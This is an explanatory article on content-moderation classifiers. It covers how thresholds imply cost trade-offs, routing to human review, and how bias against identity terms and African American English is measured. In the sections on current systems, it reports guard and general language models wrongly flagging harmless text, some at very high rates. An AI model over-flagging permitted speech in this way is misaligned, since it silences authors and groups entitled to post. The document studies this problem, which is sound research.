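Sometimes the threshold is a default that nobody chose. Classifiers in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, use a cut-off of 0.5 by default, which the library's documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes as "most likely not optimal" for a given task. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective often picked a threshold study by study without documenting why.

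Tuning for accuracy also involves a judgement about errors, because minimising their total number treats a miss and a wrongful flag as equally bad. With calibrated scores, maximising F1 weights the two errors by a ratio that depends on the quality of the classifier. If the best achievable F1 is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4 and a miss counts 1.5 times as much as a wrongful flag. If the best achievable F1 is 0.4, the cut-off is 0.2 and a miss counts four times as much. A team that switched to a worse classifier and maximised F1 again would therefore give misses more weight, even if its view of them hadn't changed.

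Other teams start by setting a limit on each kind of error. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) allows its system to miss at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag at most 10% of harmless ones. The limit on missed hate is stricter because the paper treats it as the more serious error. But if 80 of 1,000 posts are hateful, these limits permit 4 misses and 92 wrongful flags. The limits reflect concern about missed hate but don't specify how many wrongful flags would be as bad as one miss, and the thresholds that meet them depend on how well the classifier separates hateful posts from harmless ones.

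Staffing or law can also determine a threshold. If moderators can read only 500 flagged comments a day, the site may have to raise its threshold on election night, even though threats are just as serious as the day before. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. A law that penalises a platform for leaving posts up, but not for removing too many, gives it a reason to lower its threshold whatever its managers think about the harm.

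A missed threat harms its target and a wrongful removal harms the post's author, but the platform sets the threshold and may count only its own losses. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimate the cost of a moderation error from the business a company would lose when customers leave. That measure leaves out harm to victims who aren't customers or who stay despite the abuse. They also assign every error the same cost, so missing a threat counts the same as removing a joke, although they acknowledge that real costs vary with severity.

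Some people would reject any ratio of costs for the worst content. They might hold that a platform must never leave up an image of child abuse, however many harmless pictures it removes by mistake. If a miss has an infinite cost, the formula gives a threshold of 0, and the platform would have to remove everything, because no classifier is completely certain that a picture is harmless. Most people who believe in such a duty probably mean that a platform must remove the image once it knows what it is. That duty requires a standard of proof, like a criminal court's, which someone can set without thinking of it as a trade-off between the two errors.

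These are good reasons not to infer motives from thresholds, but they don't change what the system does. Suppose a site has calibrated scores and uses 0.9 only because that was the software's default. Of every 100 comments scoring just below the threshold, about 90 are harmful, and the site leaves all 100 up. The effect on authors and targets is the same whether or not anybody intended it. An operator who knows this and keeps the default is choosing it, even if for legal or practical reasons.

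When scores are calibrated, the implied cost ratio reliably shows how many errors of one kind are traded for each error of the other when the threshold moves slightly. For example, raising a threshold of 0.9 slightly produces about nine extra misses for each wrongful removal it avoids. The ratio is also useful for checking whether an operator's threshold is consistent with its stated priorities. An operator who says that misses are worse than wrongful removals has no reason based on the harm of the errors to keep a threshold above 0.5.

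The ratio shows only how bad one error is relative to the other. Elkan notes that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged, so a platform that considers both errors very harmful could use the same threshold as one that considers both minor. Using thresholds to compare the severity of threats and obscenity therefore requires an assumption about how bad wrongful removals are in each category.

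An operator without calibrated scores can still work out how bad a miss must be, relative to a wrongful flag, to justify a threshold. This only requires counting the errors at different thresholds. In the earlier example, the newspaper's system wrongly flagged 45 harmless comments and missed 20 harmful ones. If a higher threshold would cut the wrongful flags to 15 but raise the misses to 40, keeping the lower one catches 20 more harmful comments and wrongly flags 30 more harmless ones. That is justified only if a miss is at least 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful flag. The newspaper's editors can discuss whether they believe it is without knowing what a score of 0.8 means.

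The same reasoning applies when a model gives only a yes or no, because choosing a model also means choosing a mix of errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares language models by the total cost of their errors at different base rates and cost ratios. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost in most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B's was lower when at most 5% of content was harmful. Gemma-2-9B ranked first only when harmful content was common and missing it had a high cost. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a moderation model for a particular site.

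### Sending uncertain cases to people

A system can also send a comment to a human moderator. Unitary suggests two thresholds, a higher one for automatic blocking and a lower one for review. The costs determine where to set both thresholds. Suppose reviewing a comment costs C_review and the reviewer always decides correctly. Review then has a lower expected cost than leaving the comment up when *p* is above C_review ÷ C_miss, and a lower expected cost than removing it when *p* is below 1 − C_review ÷ C_wrong.

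Yadav's main example sets the cost of a miss at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5. The system should then leave up comments with a probability below 0.1, remove those above 0.5 and send the rest to a person. Changing only the cost of review gives:

| Cost of a review | Leave up below | Send to a person | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
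| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | None | 0.17 |

A site with too few moderators can assign a higher cost to review, which narrows the middle band. The system then removes more comments automatically, including many that are probably harmless. Above a cost of about 0.83, review is never worthwhile, because even the hardest automatic decision has a lower expected cost.

With these costs, the hardest decisions are at a probability of about 0.17, where leaving the comment up and removing it have the same expected cost. Many systems instead send human reviewers the comments that score closest to 0.5. Yadav compared the two approaches on 142,658 comments, using a summary measure of cost on which picking comments at random scored 0.546 and a perfect choice would have scored 0.417. After recalibration, sending the comments closest to 0.5 scored 0.554, slightly worse than random, while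 sending those closest to 0.167 scored 0.504. Sending the comments whose raw model scores were closest to 0.5 did as well as the 0.167 rule, but only because a raw score of 0.5 happened to correspond to a real probability of about 0.24.

A platform might still want people to judge the comments that divide readers, such as satire or reclaimed slurs, even if this doesn't reduce the cost of errors. To find these comments, Yadav asked the model about six specific kinds of toxicity and looked for comments where several answers were borderline. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.75 at picking out the most contested quarter of comments, compared with 0.46 for the model's own confidence. It had no advantage on a separate hate speech dataset, so a platform would have to test it on its own content.

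A system's stated costs can also differ from the ones it enforces. Bachar and colleagues train a second model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision is correct, and send the doubtful decisions to human reviewers. They set the cost of review at 0.64 of the cost of an error, so review should be worthwhile only when the decision has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. But their published cost formula adds a cost for every error the system misses and also subtracts one for every error it catches. This counts the benefit of catching an error twice, which makes review seem worthwhile above a 32% chance of error.

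The double counting also affects their results. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of English texts, they report a cost of $38 for their system, against $132 for the best existing method and $127 for trusting every decision without review. If each caught error is counted once, their figures imply that their system costs roughly $120. It would still be much cheaper than the existing method, which sends far more texts to people, but only slightly cheaper than no review.

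When moderators can't read everything in the queue, its order also matters. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system that ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much engagement they get, for people to review from the top. It uses the logarithm of engagement so that a few viral tweets don't crowd out more hateful ones with smaller audiences. If harm grows in proportion to the audience, the logarithm gives viral tweets too little weight, so choosing it is another judgement about how bad each kind of error is.

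The cost of a miss, which rises with severity, appears in the formula for the lower threshold but not in the one for the upper. If missing a credible threat costs 9 and a review costs 0.5, the system should send possible threats to a human reviewer once their probability reaches about 0.06, but remove them automatically only above 0.5. For a mild insult with a miss cost of 0.25, the better choice between removing it and leaving it up has an expected cost of at most 0.2. That is less than the cost of a review, so the system should skip review and remove insults above 0.8.

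If human review is available, the message about the daughter's bus would go to a moderator instead of being removed automatically. That works only if the moderator sees it soon. If it would sit in a queue overnight, the site could hide it until someone has read it, which would delay an ordinary message about a school run by a few hours.

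## Why did "I am a gay man" score as toxic, and how is such bias measured?

"I am a gay man" scored as toxic because the word "gay" appeared mostly in abusive comments in the classifier's training data. A threshold can't correct this, because if the word adds 0.2 to a comment's score, a site that removes everything above 0.8 will also remove comments that would have scored just over 0.6 without it. Researchers at Jigsaw found the problem in their own models, proposed a remedy, and then needed a way to measure whether it had worked.

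### How "gay" became a sign of toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments, or about 640. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in a test sample from the same collection, then about 370 of those 640, or 58%, were toxic. The last column below repeats this calculation for other words. The results are rough because the published shares are rounded.

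| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier that called every comment containing "gay" toxic would have been right more often than wrong. This classifier could in principle use the surrounding words, but it had only about 270 harmless examples of the word, so relying on the word alone caused few errors in training.

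This can happen even if raters label every comment correctly, because people do use "gay" as an insult and attack gay people online. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar imbalance in the Civil Comments archive. Raters called 8% of all comments toxic, compared with 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

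Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias in the scores from its effect on people, which depends on what a site does with the scores. A site that removes high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss anything using the word "gay". But if moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" will appear sooner than others. If the site then publishes comments in batches, the bias may not affect their authors.

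### Adding harmless examples

To reduce the bias, the researchers added harmless uses of the affected words to the classifier's training data. Harmless comments with these words were scarce on the discussion pages, so they took text from Wikipedia articles and assumed it was harmless. They checked 1,000 of these texts, and 99.5% were harmless. For each badly skewed word, they added enough text to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average for the collection. By the figures above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 additions. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

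In total they added 4,620 texts, less than 4% of the original training data. More data can improve a classifier whatever the data contains, so they also trained a control version with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles added instead. They trained each version ten times because results vary between runs.

The test inserts each of 51 identity terms, words that name a social group, into the same set of sentence templates. With any of the terms, "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, if a classifier makes more mistakes with "gay" than with "Canadian", the word itself must be the cause.

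### Error rates, AUC and pinned AUC

Six invented comments are enough to show how most of the measures work.

| Comment | Mentions gay people? | Toxic? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate gay people" | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| "You're an idiot" | No | Yes | 0.90 |
| "I am a gay man" | Yes | No | 0.70 |
| "What a stupid article" | No | Yes | 0.60 |
| "The gay couple next door have moved" | Yes | No | 0.40 |
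| "Thanks for the link" | No | No | 0.05 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.65. The system wrongly flags "I am a gay man", which is one of three harmless comments overall but one of only two that mention gay people. The false positive rate is therefore 1/3 overall and 1/2 for the group. Dixon and colleagues add up such gaps over all the terms, and do the same for the false negative rate, the share of toxic comments that the system misses:

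false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

false negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNR*ₜ*|

FPR and FNR are the error rates on the whole test set, and FPR*ₜ* and FNR*ₜ* are the rates for sentences containing the term *t*. A total of 0 means the error rate is the same for every term. In the example, "gay" contributes 1/6 to the first total. It contributes 1/3 to the second, because the system misses one of three toxic comments overall but none that mention gay people.

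Both totals depend on the threshold. AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not. It measures how well the scores put comments in order:

AUC = probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one

An AUC of 1 means every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. The three toxic and three harmless comments form nine pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with "What a stupid article" scoring lower than "I am a gay man", so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

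Calculating AUC separately for each group can miss the bias. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every comment containing the word "short" too high a score. Among those comments, the toxic ones still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUC for "short" is 0.93, the same as for "tall" and "average". The problem appears only when harmless comments containing "short" are compared with toxic comments about other people. The researchers therefore defined a new measure:

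pinned AUC*ₜ* = AUC of a set made up half of comments containing *t* and half of comments drawn from the whole collection

In their example, pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words. The pinned AUC equality difference is the sum of the gaps between each term's pinned AUC and the AUC of the whole test set.

The remedy improved every measure of bias, while adding random text improved none of them:

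| Measure | Original | Balancing text added | Random text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Total gap in false positive rates | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Total gap in false negative rates | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Total gap in pinned AUC | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

The false positive totals exceed the formula's maximum for a single classifier, which is 51 (51 gaps of at most 1 each), so they probably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. This improvement came with almost no loss of performance on ordinary comments, but two-thirds of the gap remained.

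Two years later, the same team warned against pinned AUC in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). When they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from the test set, the same classifier's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which falsely suggested less bias.

Pinned AUC rose because it is a weighted average of four AUCs, one for each way of pairing toxic and harmless comments from the two halves of the set. Each AUC is weighted by its share of all pairs. Nearly all the bias was in pairs of a harmless "gay" sentence and a toxic sentence from the general half. These fell from a quarter of all pairs in the balanced set to 17% after the deletion, which is enough to explain the rise. Real collections contain relatively few harmless comments about frequently attacked groups, so pinned AUC would tend to understate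 the bias against those groups.

### Three AUCs and two gaps

Borkan and colleagues solved this by reporting the parts separately. They call comments that mention a group the "subgroup" and all others the "background." They call toxic comments "positive" and harmless ones "negative."

| Measure | Formula | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(toxic subgroup comment scores above harmless subgroup comment) | The classifier can't tell abuse from harmless talk within the group |
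| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(toxic background comment scores above harmless subgroup comment) | Harmless comments about the group outrank real abuse, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(toxic subgroup comment scores above harmless background comment) | Abuse of the group ranks below harmless comments, so false negatives are likely |

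BPSN AUC for the six comments compares the two toxic ones that don't mention gay people (0.90 and 0.60) with the two harmless ones that do (0.70 and 0.40). The comment at 0.90 scores higher than both harmless comments, but the one at 0.60 scores higher than only one of them. Three of the four pairs are therefore in the right order, so BPSN AUC is 0.75. The other two measures are both 1, because "I hate gay people" scores higher than every harmless comment. The classifier therefore perfectly separates abuse of gay people from harmless talk about them. But to remove "What a stupid article", a site must set its threshold below 0.60, which also removes "I am a gay man".

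Two more measures, the average equality gaps, compare like with like:

positive average equality gap = ½ − P(toxic background comment scores above toxic subgroup comment)

negative average equality gap = ½ − P(harmless background comment scores above harmless subgroup comment)

Each gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A value of 0 means that comments about the group tend to score neither higher nor lower than other comments, and a positive value means that they tend to score higher. In the example, both gaps are at the maximum of 0.5. The gaps can detect a shift in scores that is too small to make any harmless comment score higher than a toxic one. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, all three AUCs were at least 0.99, but both gaps were 0.42.

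Five measures for each of many groups are useful for diagnosis, but a contest needs a single score. In 2019, Jigsaw ran a competition on Kaggle to build a toxicity classifier with less of this bias. A quarter of each entry's score was its overall AUC, and each of the three group AUCs supplied another quarter. To combine one kind of AUC over *N* groups, Jigsaw used a power mean:

*M* = ((*m*₁*ᵖ* + *m*₂*ᵖ* + … + *m*<sub>N</sub>*ᵖ*) ÷ *N*)^(1/*p*), with *p* = −5

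Here *m*₁ is the AUC for the first group, and so on. With *p* = 1 this would be an ordinary average, but a negative power gives low values more weight. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and a ninth has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 but the power mean is 0.83. Raising the ninth group to 0.65 adds 0.034 to the power mean, while raising one of the others from 0.95 to 1 adds only 0.002. Contestants therefore had a strong reason to work on the group their classifier handled worst. Choosing −5 is a judgement about how much the worst-off group should count, and a different power could change which entry wins.

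### What changed in Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier with the sixth, which Jigsaw had built using Dixon and colleagues' remedy. These are some results on the template sentences:

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative gap, first version | Negative gap, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
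| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The first version scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time, which is worse than chance. The sixth version did so 9% of the time.

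The negative gap hardly changed for "gay". A value of 0.47 means that a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than 97% of harmless sentences without it, compared with 98% before. The later version scored these sentences below most of the toxic ones, but a cautious site with a low threshold would still have flagged them before most other harmless sentences.

The model showed more bias on real comments than on the templates, and its progress was less consistent. On comments under 100 characters, the sixth version did better than the first for most groups and measures. In the first version, the scores of toxic and harmless short comments about gay people had overlapped almost completely. Over comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. The remedy may not have carried over to longer text, but longer comments had also shown less bias to begin with, and Jigsaw had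 added mostly short balancing text. The scores for comments mentioning black or Asian people didn't improve, and Jigsaw had added no balancing text for those groups.

Dixon and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that balancing works than the comparison of Perspective's first and sixth versions, because the experiment had a control. Jigsaw could have changed other things between those versions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the added text.

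### What these measures can miss

All of these measures assume the labels are right. If raters had called "I am a gay man" toxic, a high score for it would count as correct, and a classifier that had learned the raters' prejudice would appear unbiased. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and partly avoid it by using templates, whose labels hardly anyone would dispute, and by collecting many ratings for each real comment. But few people write sentences as simple as the templates, and the real comments hardest to label are probably also the ones where raters' prejudices matter most.

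Measures based on ranking can also hide errors at the threshold a site uses. Suppose harmless comments about a group all score 0.75, other harmless comments score 0.1 and all toxic comments score at least 0.9. All three AUCs are then 1. A site with a threshold of 0.8 makes no mistakes, but one with a threshold of 0.7 removes every harmless comment about the group. The negative gap is 0.5 in both cases, so it measures the shift in scores but not whether the shift does any harm. To find that out, an operator has to compare false positive rates at its own threshold. Equal error rates may still not be the right goal, because they can conflict with calibration when some groups attract more abuse than others.

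Searching for a list of 51 terms finds only a small part of how people talk about identity, and words such as "black" and "white" usually have nothing to do with race. The list would also miss comments about "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in any god", two examples from Borkan and colleagues. They instead had raters label which groups each of 450,000 comments mentioned. This finds more of the relevant text, but it costs far more than a word search and still covers only the groups on the raters' list.

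Finally, text about a group differs from text by its members. Dixon and colleagues studied only the content of comments because sites rarely know who wrote them. The 51 terms on their list don't show who the writer is, since a heterosexual politician arguing about marriage law may use several and a gay man writing about something else may use none. A classifier could treat all 51 terms equally and still give higher scores to the dialect a group speaks or to slurs its members have reclaimed. Chance and Chang found that Llama Guard 3 flags reclaimed uses of some slurs at high rates.

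### Do current systems still over-flag identity terms?

Commercial classifiers still gave higher scores to some identity terms in 2024, seven years after Dixon and colleagues described the problem. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In one test, they replaced only the word for a minority in a sentence with a word for the corresponding majority. This avoids the problem with labels, because both versions of a neutral sentence should get the same score, whatever the right score is.

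"Gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Words for LGBTQ people raised scores in all five services, on both template sentences and real posts. But in most of the tests, words for Latino people produced slightly lower scores than "white" did. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of the services' mistakes. Neutral sentences that named a group accounted for 27% of the explanations they recorded for Microsoft's false positives, but only 6% for Perspective's. Jigsaw's earlier work may have helped. However, on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements about minorities, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones. A classifier that relies on obvious words will miss hatred expressed politely, so a low false positive rate alone doesn't show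 that it has stopped relying on those words.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five systems, including two language models, Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude. It measures bias by dividing a group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset. If a system wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts about disability and 5% of all harmless texts, the ratio is 2. Seven of the nine groups, including men and white people, had ratios above 1. The exceptions were Christians and straight people. Most groups can be above average because many texts mention no group, so the result suggests that texts about identity in general are more likely to be wrongly flagged, not only those about minorities.

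The systems also made different mistakes for different groups, tending to flag harmless text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hateful, and text about either gay or straight people as sexual. Balancing the training data for toxicity alone wouldn't fix all of these mistakes. The systems made fewer of them on film and television plots and other longer texts typical of chatbot use than on short comments.

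Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups to seven systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Hate scores for the same sentence differed markedly between systems, especially when the sentence was about certain groups. A site that switches systems may therefore change which groups it moderates most heavily, even if its written policy stays the same.

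*Safety-Flag* found similarly large differences in 2026, when it tested six open language models on 100 harmless and 100 hateful statements from ToxiGen:

| Model | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% |

One of the harmless statements describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. Llama and Mistral both flagged it, much as the 2017 classifier would have. But Llama flagged an average of 85% of harmless texts across all seven test sets, most of which have little to do with identity, so the 94% it flagged in this set isn't good evidence of bias against particular groups. Both models are also small and two to three years old, so their results are weak evidence about the best current models.

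Over six test sets, the four guard models in the same study wrongly flagged between 4% and 19% of harmless texts, while the general models averaged 33%. The two guard models with the fewest false alarms, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, also missed the most harmful texts, 50% and 35%. The study doesn't break these errors down by group, so a guard model with a low average could still make most of its mistakes on a single group.

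Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, did compare groups. They gave three guard models sentences from the web that at least one filter for training data had already flagged. The guard models flagged these shares of the sentences that mentioned each group:

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 38% | 19% | 30% |
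| MD-Judge | 33% | 48% | 31% | 43% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 44% | 68% | 42% | 57% |

The pattern is consistent, but these are shares of all sentences, including harmful ones, and the sentences about each group differ in more than the group they mention. One of the filters, which searches for sexual vocabulary, flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people, so pornographic pages could explain much of the gap. Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, and the same word filter flagged 99% of them, which suggests that these pages were mostly sexual.

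On the other hand, two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 91% of those the guard models flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were wrong, although two annotators are a small panel and the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. Replacing "trans woman" with "woman" in the same sentences and counting how often the verdict changed would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the page it came from.

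## Are dialects and languages scored on the same scale?

Harm scores don't mean the same thing in every dialect and language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, the two sentences mean the same thing. Scores can also be far too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A site that removed anything scoring above 0.8 would have removed the harmless AAE sentence and published the Hindi insult.

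### What a shift of 0.1 does

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 harmless comments in dialect A and 1,000 in dialect B. The comments say the same things, but the classifier scores every comment in dialect B 0.1 higher, up to the maximum of 1.

| Score | Comments in dialect A | Comments in dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 885 | 820 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 45 | 65 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 30 |
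| 0.8 to 0.9 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 7 | 20 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the forum wrongly flags 20 comments in dialect A and 40 in dialect B, so the shift doubles the false positive rate from 2% to 4%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces wrongful flags in both dialects, but dialect B then has almost three times as many as dialect A (20 against 7). At 0.5 it has only 1.6 times as many (180 against 115). The ratio grows with the threshold because few harmless comments score near the top, so the shift pushes more of them over a high threshold than were already above it.

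### The first measurements

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one from 2017 with 24,783 tweets and one from 2018 with about 100,000. They used each tweet's words to estimate the probability that it was in African American English (AAE). This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the 2017 data (0.42) and with "abusive" in the 2018 data (0.35).

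They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that raters had not called abusive, the 2018 classifier labeled 26% of those in AAE as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English (English with the vocabulary typical of white users). For the "offensive" label in the 2017 data, the figures were 46% and 9%.

The 46% figure is less reliable than it looks. It covers every AAE tweet outside the "offensive" category, including tweets that raters had labelled as hate speech. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) divided the same data in the same way and found that raters had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic and only 49 tweets harmless. They also ran classifiers of the same design on 20,000 other AAE tweets, which they assumed were all harmless. The classifier trained on the 2017 data flagged 24% of them as offensive,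 and the one trained on the 2018 data flagged 16% as abusive. Some of those tweets probably were abusive, so the true error rates would be a little lower.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-counting classifiers on five collections of tweets. They applied each to tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE ("black-aligned") and people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. These are the results for one category from each collection:

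| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| US crowd workers, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

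These are shares of all tweets, so they could partly reflect real differences in what people wrote. To reduce that problem, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets containing the same word. Among tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", the classifier trained on the 2017 crowd workers' labels called 58% of black-aligned tweets hate speech, compared with 65% of white-aligned ones, which is the direction most people would want. But among tweets containing "bitch", the 2018 classifier called 7.4% of black-aligned tweets hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Vocabulary explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

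### Sampling, labels and amplification

The bias could come from the tweets that researchers collected, the people who labelled them, or the way the classifier learned from the labels.

Data collection clearly played a part. The 2017 dataset came from a Twitter search for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues explain that some of those terms were common in AAE and appeared on Twitter far more often than the rest of the list, so the search returned too much AAE. Topic may matter too. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) found that some topics in the 2018 data were both disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive.

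For the raters' part, there is an experiment. Sap and colleagues asked three separate groups of crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the text. The second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The instructions for the third group asked them to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets:

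| What raters knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% wasn't statistically significant, but the others were. The tweets were the same in each group, so raters' labels must depend partly on who they think is speaking. The lower figures aren't necessarily right, though. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of the raters were white.

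Raters' racist beliefs seem to affect their ratings of posts in African American English (AAE) less than their ratings of anti-Black posts. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) surveyed 641 Americans about their attitudes and had them rate 15 posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also tended to rate AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Racist beliefs therefore account for about a third of the variation between raters on anti-Black posts and less than 1% on AAE posts.

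In one study, Black and white raters didn't differ detectably in how offensive they found posts in African American English (AAE), so hiring more Black raters might not remove the bias. But only five of the posts were in AAE, and none contained swear words. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, many containing swearing or slurs, conservative raters judged AAE posts to be more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did.

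A classifier can also make the raters' bias worse. If it flags an AAE tweet that raters had cleared, it has learned from other tweets that AAE predicts toxicity, much as Jigsaw's early models learned that "gay" did. Sap and colleagues' 2017 classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, at 94% against 88%, probably because raters had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets toxic. An operator who checked only accuracy would have thought it served AAE speakers better.

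Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* that changing the labels reduced dialect bias more than changing how a classifier learned from the existing labels. To get new labels, they used a language model to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, then relabelled those whose translation a classifier considered harmless. The result suggests that the labels were a major cause of the bias, although no person checked the new ones. Nobody outside Jigsaw can run such a test on Perspective, because Jigsaw didn't document in enough detail who its raters were, what instructions they followed or which texts they saw.

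### Guessing a dialect from a tweet

Most of this evidence depends on one dialect detector, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They matched the locations of tweets with US census data and learned which words were common in areas with more Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. The detector uses these words to estimate how much of a tweet belongs to each group's language. Researchers usually count a tweet as AAE if the estimate for Black residents' language is at least 80%.

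The detector identifies African American English (AAE), a style of writing, not the writer's race. In a survey of Twitter users, its AAE estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether people described themselves as African American. Many Black Americans don't tweet in AAE, and some people of other races do.

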